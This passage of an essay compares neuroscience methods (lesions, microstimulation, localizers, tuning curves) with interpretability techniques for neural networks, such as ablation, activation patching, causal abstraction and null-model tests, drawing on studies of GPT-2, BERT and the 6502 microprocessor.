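| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two parts can do a job alone, someone who removed one at a time would conclude that neither contributes. Eye movement control is close to this case. *Methods matter* reports that permanent loss of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, causes only temporary difficulties, while loss of both causes lasting ones.

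In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) compared the effects of silencing one part of the brain and silencing two to work out how the parts are connected. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited just over a second, and then licked to the left or right. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicted the direction of the lick. When the researchers used light to briefly silence the premotor cortex in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return.

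According to Hu and colleagues, the plan might depend on one hemisphere's own dynamics, both hemispheres might hold it redundantly, or each might need the other. Silencing one hemisphere shows that it can recover the lost plan, and silencing both shows that it needs the other hemisphere intact to do so. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each side could then maintain the plan alone. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and the connection between them lets one correct the other. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* states the opposite prediction that if one region determines the choice for the whole network, a brief disturbance there should leave a lasting bias.

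The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model's score for the correct name was on average about 3.6 higher than its score for the wrong one, and the correct name scored higher in over 99% of cases. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

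Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where they make a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's score difference.

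Removing the three name movers that do most of the copying reduced the score difference by only about 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little, began to copy the name in their place. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers.

The backups are nearly silent until the main heads are gone, so a plain "A or B" does not quite describe the arrangement. The hippocampus may offer a closer parallel. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a study in which researchers silenced cells that had been active while mice were in a place associated with cocaine, and other cells that had been quiet became active instead. But the mice lost their preference for the place, so the new cells did not preserve the old behaviour, as the replacement heads did in GPT-2.

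Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, since a network that loses random units during training may learn backup components. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found that self-repair is incomplete and varies a great deal between inputs. Some of it requires no backup component, because language models rescale their activations before the output, so removing one contribution increases the effect of the rest.

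Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, whereas suddenly silencing Nif made Nif look more important than it is. In both cases the measurement includes the reaction of the rest of the system. Millière and Buckner mention many studies in which researchers disabled attention heads without much loss of performance and concluded that the heads were superfluous. Some may be, but this test can't distinguish a useless head from one with a backup.

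### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, for example the sentence above and the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, for which the answer is "John". The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the first sentence and save every activation.
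2. Run the second sentence and record its output.
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved value from the first run.
4. Let the later layers compute their results from this mixture, and measure how far the answer moves towards "Mary".

Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 1 after patching. The head has then restored $(1 - (-3)) / (3 - (-3))$, or two thirds, of the difference. Causal mediation analysis calls the change in the output the indirect effect. For a measure $m$, an input $x$ and a component $z$ that normally has the value $z_1$, Mueller and colleagues write it as

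$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$

where "do" means that the researcher imposes the value $z_2$.

Patching can reveal causes that ablation misses. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare removing a component from a run that succeeds with restoring it in a run that fails:

| System | Remove A from the successful run | Restore A in the failed run |
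|---|---|---|
| Output = A or B | No effect | Full recovery |
| Output = A and B | Complete failure | No effect |

Restoring therefore finds both causes where single lesions find neither. It would still miss the backup heads, because they do little in the successful run and there is almost nothing to copy. Wang and colleagues found them by removing the name movers and then searching again. A systematic search would take a lot of computation, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

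A researcher can also prevent self-repair from hiding part of a head's effect. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score difference, but removing it lowers the total by only 1 because later heads make up the other 2. If the researcher holds those later heads at their original values, the total falls by the full 3. Wang and colleagues used a similar method, path patching, to measure what each head sends directly to the output. To do the same, Otchy and colleagues would have needed to silence Nif while making every neuron in HVC behave as it did before.

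Ablation and patching have different origins. Millière and Buckner trace ablation to the 1980s, when researchers disabled random units and found that networks, like brains, tend to decline gradually with damage. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a reading network to compare its errors with those of patients with acquired dyslexia. Mueller and colleagues trace patching to ideas from the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and credit Jesse Vig and colleagues with using these ideas to popularise causal interventions on language models in 2020.

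### Testing a whole algorithm

Researchers can find that a component matters without learning what it computes. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop at this point and treat a component's location as an explanation, a habit they also find in cognitive neuroscience.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be using, then checks whether swapping an internal state changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention.

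Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result in some location and then adds $z$. The researcher runs the base input 1, 2, 3, whose sum is 6, and the source input 4, 5, 7, whose sum is 16. Then the researcher runs the base input again with the state of that location copied from the source run. The new output depends on what the location holds:

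| Content of the location | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The complete sum | 16 |

An ablation would probably produce a wrong answer in every row but the first. The swap distinguishes the hypotheses because each predicts a different answer. The hypothesis under test predicts 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and measures how often the network gives the predicted output, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. If the predictions hold for every variable in the algorithm and all combinations of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it is a simpler description that behaves the same way under intervention. In later work, Geiger and colleagues searched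 by computer for a direction or group of directions that holds the variable, since a network may not store it in separate units.

Activation patching has no close counterpart in a brain. The experimenter would have to record every relevant cell on one trial and then force the same cells into the same state on another, replacing their activity rather than adding to it. Feedback would carry the change back to earlier areas, and the brain would be in a different state by the next trial. In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues came closer than an electrode can by using light to activate small groups of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, selected for their preferred orientation. The mice responded as they did to stripes of that orientation. The experiment still imitated a state instead of transferring one. Microstimulation in MT could show that a signal for upward motion affects the decision, but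 no one could insert the exact signal from an earlier trial and check whether it produced that trial's answer.

### A localizer from brain imaging

In one case, interpretability researchers adopted a neuroscientific procedure almost unchanged. Language areas vary slightly in location between people, so Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues find them in each person with a short scan called a functional localizer. The person reads sentences and lists of meaningless but pronounceable words, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences.

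In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model sentences and strings of non-words, and compared the two sets of activations for every unit with a statistic of the form

$t = \dfrac{\bar a_{\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{sentences}}/n + v_{\text{non-words}}/n}}$

where $\bar a$ is the unit's average activation, $v$ its variance and $n$ the number of examples of each kind. A unit that averages 3 for sentences and 1 for non-words, with a variance of 4 for both and 100 examples of each, has a $t$ of about 7. The researchers took the 1% of units with the strongest preference as the model's language network.

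AlKhamissi and colleagues then set these units to zero, and performance on language tests dropped drastically. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units did not cause this drop. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language areas better than randomly chosen units did. They also tried localizers for demanding reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs, and found specialised units in some models but large differences between models.

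The origin is beyond doubt here, and the ablation adds causal evidence that a brain scan can't provide. But the selection always returns 1% of the units, whether or not the model has anything like a separate language system, so the claim of specialisation depends on the ablation and its controls. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues showed in *BERT Busters* (2021) that disabling a handful of unusually large features can cripple a language model. Random units are a weak control because a localizer might pick up such features, while a random sample would mostly miss them. Control units with similarly large activations would be a better comparison.

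Conversely, people with severe damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. The same test is difficult to run on a language model. The model receives the arithmetic as text, so a damaged model may fail because it can't read the problem.

### Effects that mislead

Even a clear causal effect may be a poor guide to where to edit a network. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They added noise to the vectors for the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. The strongest effects were in the middle layers, and they could edit weights there to make the model output that the tower was in Rome.

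Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) then asked, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, whether the best layer to edit was the one where this tracing located the fact. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where edits would succeed. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers who located the facts may have misunderstood what those layers do, because they had no step-by-step account of how the model produces the answer. The results are also compatible with accurate tracing, because information that passes through one layer during recall may be overridden by a change in another.

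Patching a direction instead of whole units brings a further risk. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) showed that a patch can work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Take three units with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and an output of

$2h_2 + h_3$

The network computes $x$ entirely through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching only the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it should after a perfect patch, even though the third unit has not changed.

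Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found examples in GPT-2 small on the same indirect-object task. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is so broad that it also counts some reasonable explanations as illusions. The example still shows that a successful patch is not enough to establish how the network normally computes its answer. Checking whether the patch moves units outside their usual values would reveal the problem here, because the second unit is never active on ordinary inputs. Microstimulation carries the same risk, because the current may activate a combination of cells that no visual scene would activate together.

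Causal abstraction has an equivalent weakness if the researcher may translate between the network and the algorithm in any way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that under reasonable assumptions some translation will match any network to any algorithm. By training very flexible translations, they also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized language models that could not do the indirect-object task.

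A powerful enough translation can carry out the computation itself, just as an unlimited decoder applied to the retina can. Most researchers prevent this by restricting the translation to linear maps, but they then have to assume that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the test may reject a correct algorithm.

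## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Sutter and colleagues could tell that a perfect score meant nothing because they knew their randomly initialized models couldn't do the task. Nobody knows the right explanation in advance for a brain or a trained language model, so a wrong one can go unnoticed. So researchers in both fields have tested their methods on systems they already understand and on systems that contain nothing to explain.

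### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a virtually identical version, Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had removed the 6502's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A simulation based on this wiring diagram could run old video games and record the state of every transistor and wire.

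Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small internal stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead researchers towards this description.

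Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation started each game and ran it for ten seconds of game time with nobody playing. To imitate lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
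| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No part of the chip is specialised for a game, though by the usual reasoning some of the 186 would count as *Donkey Kong* transistors. Suppose that one transistor helps an adder handle sums above 255, and that only *Donkey Kong* happens to compute such a sum while starting up. Lesioning that transistor would stop only that game, and the experimenter would learn almost nothing about addition.

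To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they present has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

They also looked for structure in all the transistors at once, using non-negative matrix factorization. If $X$ is the table of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, the method looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

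$X \approx WH$

Here $H$ contains a few signals that rise and fall over time, and $W$ gives how much each signal contributes to each transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording used six signals, chosen by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. Two of the six followed the phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

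Neuroscientists would normally take such matches as a sign that these variables are important to how the brain works. The matches are correct here, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it computes. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in *Pitfall* it failed to detect the influence in the opposite direction. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

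Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a complete wiring diagram, and they could make unlimited lesions, so missing data can't explain the result. Interpretability researchers have the same kind of access to the networks they study.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist whose objection appears in Anixneuseis' *Through a glass, darkly*, thinks the 6502 could hardly be less like a brain, because such primitive chips process information one step at a time while a brain performs many computations at once. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a processor's hierarchy of modules. If the brain has no such hierarchy, failing to find one in a chip is weaker evidence against the methods.

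Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors to brains requires care, but they argue that brains also have modules and prominent oscillations, and that many of the differences should make the chip the easier case. The chip is small and free of noise, and it has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. This is a good answer to objections about complexity, but it doesn't address the objection that lesion studies assume a different kind of system. Removing any one of about 44% of the chip's transistors stops all three games from running, whereas most brains can lose a single neuron without any visible effect.

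The experiments were also crude. Starting up a game involves many computations, whereas a neuroscientist would try to design tasks that isolate one. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, though they doubt that anyone can isolate a computation so cleanly in a brain. They say they are criticizing the naive use of these methods.

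Jonas and Kording also didn't try anything like an interchange intervention. Someone who suspected that eight particular wires hold a number could copy the wires' state from one run into another and check whether the next sum changes by the predicted amount. That would probably work on a 6502, but the experimenter first has to suspect that the wires form a register. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about adders, which they could have searched for if they had known to expect them. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods don't generate the right hypotheses than that experiments can't confirm them.

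Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends artificial networks as a test bed instead, because they resemble brains more closely than a chip does and acquire their abilities through learning. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because a researcher who knows the answer may credit the method with a discovery that came from prior knowledge. The search for matches with 25 known signals may have this problem, since a neuroscientist has no such list for the brain.

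In Lindsay's procedure, the researcher applies a method to a trained network, uses the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and tests it with a new experiment on the same network. If the prediction fails, the method has not explained how the network works. But the new experiment will usually be an intervention, and interventions can also mislead, through self-repair or patches that activate otherwise unused pathways. Testing the methods on a system whose workings are already known can expose such errors.

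*System Identification of Neural Systems* replaces brain recordings with the activations of known networks and tests whether linear encoders and CKA can identify the network that produced them. The methods' success varied widely and depended on factors unrelated to the network's architecture. Even perfect recordings may therefore not show which architecture is right.

### The dead salmon and 600 tests

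In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, a standard analysis of the time found voxels significantly related to the task. Bennett and colleagues had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests.

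Researchers commonly call a result significant if noise alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That is a reasonable rule for a single test. An analysis of 600 voxels without any signal would be expected to return

$600 \times 0.05 = 30$

false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of avoiding them altogether is $0.95^{600}$, or about 4 in 100 trillion. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each voxel then has to reach $0.05/600$, about 0.00008, and the chance of even one false positive in the whole analysis is at most 5%. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) notes that fMRI research now has strict rules for such corrections.

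*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, each labelled positive or negative. In every layer, they averaged each sentence's activations over its words and found the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the label, and many did at the 0.05 level.

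Such correlations can be weak. With 300 sentences, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 in either direction counts as significant. If there were 12 layers with 50 components each, a Bonferroni correction for the 600 tests would raise that threshold to about 0.23. According to the paper, its correlations would probably not survive this kind of correction.

The researchers also trained a probe on each layer of the random network, and the probes predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. No statistical correction will remove this result, because the effect is real. A random network still turns each word into numbers by a fixed rule, so sentences that contain "terrible" produce systematically different activations from sentences that don't. The probe can learn that difference, and more sentences would only make the result more significant. A random BERT therefore carries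 plenty of information about the reviews, unlike the dead salmon, which carries none about the photographs. But the probes' success doesn't show that the network has computed whether the critic liked the film.

### What a random network adds

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher analyses it in exactly the same way as the real system to find out what the method reports without the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a trained network with many copies of the same design that have random weights. If $T$ is the score, such as a probe's accuracy, and $B$ is the number of random networks, then

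$p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is $8/101$, or about 0.08, and the result isn't significant. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained one.

The control tasks described earlier keep the network and randomize the labels, which measures how much a probe can memorise. Randomizing the network and keeping the labels measures how much of a probe's success comes from information already present in the input. The paper tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

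- **Sentiment in BERT.** With 1,000 sentences, the probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Every layer seemed informative by the usual standard, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the last random layer, while the last trained layers were clearly better than the random ones.

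The sentiment result shows only that this experiment can't distinguish what the layers have computed from what the words alone provide. It doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, and the gap between trained and random networks did widen in the later layers. In the third task, the null model made a positive finding more credible because it separated the contribution of the trained layers from that of the word vectors.

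SAEs need the same comparison. Researchers often judge SAE latents automatically, by having one language model describe what activates a latent and a second model use the description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the latent's interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that these scores fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. This is probably because a random network preserves the identity of words, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. The scores may describe the latents accurately, but they can't be evidence that the latents reveal what the network learned.

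Besides randomizing the whole network, a researcher can randomize a single block of layers, rotate a layer's activations at random, or use a copy of the network from early in training. Each of these tests something different. Neuroscientists can shuffle stimulus labels but can't rewire a brain's synapses at random and scan it again.

A result can pass all these tests and still be only one of several explanations that fit. If A and B both copy the input in the earlier system, which needs only one of them, then A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfect circuits when researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. But if researchers also set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B can't predict. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving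 only the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate circuits.

### Networks built to order

Interpretability researchers can also build a network around a circuit of their choice. In 2023, David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues released Tracr, a tool for doing this. The user writes a short program in a language designed to match the operations of a Transformer, and Tracr translates it into weights. One such program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "x a x x", it outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The network needs one component that marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and one attention head that averages these marks. A method for finding circuits should return these two components and the connection between them.

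Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr networks to test ACDC, a method that goes through a network's connections and deletes those that make little difference to the output. ACDC could recover both circuits, but this is an easy test. Tracr gives each variable its own direction and leaves most weights at zero, so there is no superposition and little that could act as a backup.

InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a collection of test networks that look more like normal ones. They learn their weights by ordinary optimisation, but the training also rewards them for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and penalises any influence from components outside the intended circuit, so the researchers still know which parts matter. ACDC also did well in their comparison of methods, and an approximation based on derivatives came close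 with much less computation.

These successes show that the methods can find a circuit when there is a single compact one. They are weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the backup name movers act only after another component has failed. Penalising every component outside the circuit removes such backups. Lindsay warns that in neuroscience, too, tidy synthetic data may lead researchers to design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect.

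Researchers can also test methods on a network whose variables they know, even if they don't know its circuit. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, and those moves and the rules determine the board at each point in a game. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a report that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features. Linear probes can read most of the board from the same network, so much of the information the SAEs missed was present in it. This is stronger evidence against the SAEs than a failure on an ordinary language model would be, because nobody has a complete list of what SAEs should find there.

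### How many experiments a circuit may need

Even a flawless method might need too many experiments. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form $2^{144}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. If any of these could be the smallest set that can perform a task, there are too many to check one at a time. It remains an open question whether a more efficient search could always avoid this problem.

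Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many natural questions about circuits are intractable even for simple layered networks. One such question is how to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Under standard assumptions in computer science, any algorithm that answers such a question for every network needs time that grows explosively with the network's size. Many of these questions stay hard even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would do.

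More modest questions can be easy to answer. A researcher can put the 144 heads in any order, keep the first $k$ and ablate the rest. The network fails with none of the heads and succeeds with all of them, so at some point adding one more head turns failure into success. A binary search over $k$ finds such a point in at most eight tests. The resulting circuit can do the task and contains at least one head it needs, but it may also contain dozens that contribute nothing.

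The Transmitter's *Trading places* applies these complexity results to both fields. It describes how neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict neural activity, while machine-learning researchers use the tools of neuroscience to look for causal explanations. The essay argues that those tools meet the same barrier in brains and artificial networks. Fully understanding a circuit may require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Interventions can also tie a function to the wrong place, and a simplified description of a network's activity can match its behaviour on familiar data but fail on new kinds of data. The essay concludes that these problems should worry neuroscientists as much as interpretability researchers, and adds that neuroscientists keep using these tools largely for lack of better ones.

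According to the essay, better prediction doesn't overcome the barrier. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms have eased, but treating the headaches wouldn't bring those symptoms back. A causal explanation must identify the relations that still hold under such interventions, and finding them requires experiments on the system's parts.

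The argument from complexity applies to brains as well as networks, since the number of possible circuits depends on the number of parts, whatever they are made of. But it concerns the worst case. Computer scientists routinely solve large instances of problems that are intractable in general, because the instances that arise in practice have helpful structure, and trained networks may have such structure too. Neuroscientists are currently limited more by experimental time than by this complexity. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* already form 45,451 pairs, and an experimenter trying to silence every pair would run out of time long before the exponential growth mattered. In a network, the same number of double ablations is a routine computation, so the theoretical limit could become the practical one.

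## Whether the likeness lies in the methods or in the research strategy

No single method in the earlier sections was enough to explain how a brain or a network works, and the most convincing results came from combining several. Kästner and Crook think this is where interpretability most resembles the study of living things. They argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it the way biologists investigate an organism, with a coordinated strategy for discovering how its parts work together.

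### Operations, activities and a practice

Kästner and Crook contrast this strategy with most research on explainable AI, which develops separate tools for separate questions, an approach they call "divide and conquer". One such tool, LIME, approximates a classifier with a simple linear model to show which parts of an input mattered most for a decision. Another kind could tell a rejected loan applicant which changes to the application would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook consider these tools useful but think that combining their outputs cannot explain the system as a whole. Without such an explanation, it is hard to predict what the system will do in untested situations.

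Their example is CLIP's vulnerability to misleading writing. When a label reading "phone" makes CLIP mistake an apple for a phone, a tool that highlights the label correctly identifies the cause of the mistake, but doesn't explain why CLIP relies on writing. CLIP does so because it has units that respond both to a thing and to its name, which implies that other labels will also mislead it.

Kästner and Crook call the smallest steps of the strategy operations. An operation is a single measurement, manipulation or transformation of data, such as making an image that activates one unit. Researchers combine operations into larger activities:

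- Decomposition breaks a capacity down into simpler functions.
- Localization assigns each function to a part of the system.
- Recomposition builds the system, or a piece of it, back up from the parts.

These activities form a practice when a research community coordinates them, with shared concepts, tools, skills and standards of evidence, and uses the results to refine its hypotheses.

In a footnote, Kästner and Crook accept that some interpretability methods have direct analogues in neuroscience, but they place the similarity they care about "at the level of research strategies not at the level of individual methods". This could mean only that the two fields pursue similar strategies, whether or not their methods are alike. It could also mean that the likeness between individual methods matters less, a stronger claim that has to be tested against the comparisons made so far.

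### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that contains the car detector. The team used feature visualization on the units in the first five layers, labelled each unit, and grouped the units into families, such as colour contrasts, lines, curves and Gabor filters, which detect small striped patches. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors in layer 3b back towards the input.

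The resulting circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its description is short. Gabor filters feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, and the curve detectors combine these.

An example with invented weights shows how the last stage could work. A detector covers three neighbouring positions and receives input from detectors of rising, flat and falling lines at each one. It gives a weight of 1 to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right, and a weight of −1 to every other combination of line and position.

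| Stimulus | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising: 1 | Flat: 1 | Falling: 1 | 3 |
| Horizontal line | Flat: −1 | Flat: 1 | Flat: −1 | −1 |
| Upside-down arch | Falling: −1 | Flat: 1 | Rising: −1 | −1 |

As with the car detector, a researcher can read the unit's preference from its weights.

The team checked that the curve detectors responded as expected to natural photographs instead of relying on the optimised images. The units could still have learned a fixed list of curved objects rather than curves in general, so the team drew artificial curves and varied their colour and whether they were filled in. The detectors responded to curves regardless of either.

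Finally, one member of the team built a curve detector with the same structure, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. It responded to test stimuli much as the learned detectors did. This is strong evidence that the team's description of the circuit is broadly right, because a badly mistaken one would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. It isn't conclusive, since two different circuits can respond alike to every stimulus in a test. A matching response also doesn't show what later layers do with the curves. To find out, a researcher could replace the learned detectors with the hand-built ones and see whether the network still recognises photographs.

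Each step in this investigation made up for a weakness in an earlier one. Kästner and Crook call this coordination, and they present the case as a proof of principle. The case is also favourable, because the early layers of an image network have relatively few distinct units, and many of them are easy to label.

The comparison with biology is weakest at recomposition. Hubel and Wiesel also chose new stimuli in response to earlier results and proposed how a neuron's inputs add up, but nobody can build a replacement for part of a cat's visual cortex. Neuroscientists usually have to recompose a circuit in a simulation, like the model of HVC in the songbird study, and the simulation leaves out whatever they don't know about the tissue.

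### The methods side by side

The pairs of methods from the earlier sections vary a great deal in how much they have in common:

| Brain and network | Same procedure | Documented descent | Same inference | Same failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVPA and probing | Yes | Very little | Yes, but a failed decoder means more in a network | Yes: the system may not use what the decoder reads |
| RSA and CKA | Nearly | Yes for the question, no for the formula | Yes | Yes: confounded stimuli |
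| Tuning and feature visualization | Partly: only a network supplies derivatives | Not established | Yes, within the stimuli tried | Yes: a label may fit only those stimuli |
| Sparse coding and SAEs | Nearly | Yes, together with other sources | No: one explained receptive fields, the other lists a network's features | Partly: both impose sparsity |
| Lesions and ablation | Similar | Partly | Yes: the part matters under this intervention | Yes: the rest of the system reacts |
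| Microstimulation and steering | Similar | Not established | Yes | Yes: both can create unnatural states |
| Activation patching | No close counterpart in a brain | No: it came from theories of causation | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Functional localizer | Yes | Yes | Stronger in a network, because ablation can follow | Not compared |

This table gives some support to the bolder reading of Kästner and Crook's claim. The methods of the two fields are not all related in the same way, so an analogy based entirely on a list of matching methods would rest on very different kinds of likeness.

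The column of failures also supports them. In most of these cases, researchers found the problem by adding a different kind of experiment. They compared decoding with reaction times, checked an optimised image against photographs, or silenced two regions after silencing one.

The likeness lies at least partly in individual methods, not only in the research strategy. Haufe and colleagues developed a correction for misleading decoder weights in brain scans, and it applies directly to probes. The correction multiplies the weights by a covariance matrix, which researchers would not have learned to do from a shared strategy alone. When two methods perform the same calculation, a lesson learned in one field transfers to the other in full detail.

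### Whether the whole framework came from neuroscience

The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey thinks the two fields share much more than a research strategy. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) writes that his field inherits "almost every concept, method and standard" from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units. He is objecting to the common view that interpretability has no paradigm yet, meaning a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for judging contributions.

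Sharkey's list of inherited concepts includes the ideas that networks represent things, that representations are spread over many units and can overlap, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. For methods, he compares searching for the inputs that most activate a unit to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, and intervening on networks to cooling or destroying brain tissue. The two fields also share a standard for what counts as a contribution, since both have treated finding a strikingly selective cell or unit as a contribution in itself. Sharkey describes interpretability as "spiritually a branch of neuroscience", but he calls his argument vague and says that the choice of a parent field is subjective. He thinks interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning.

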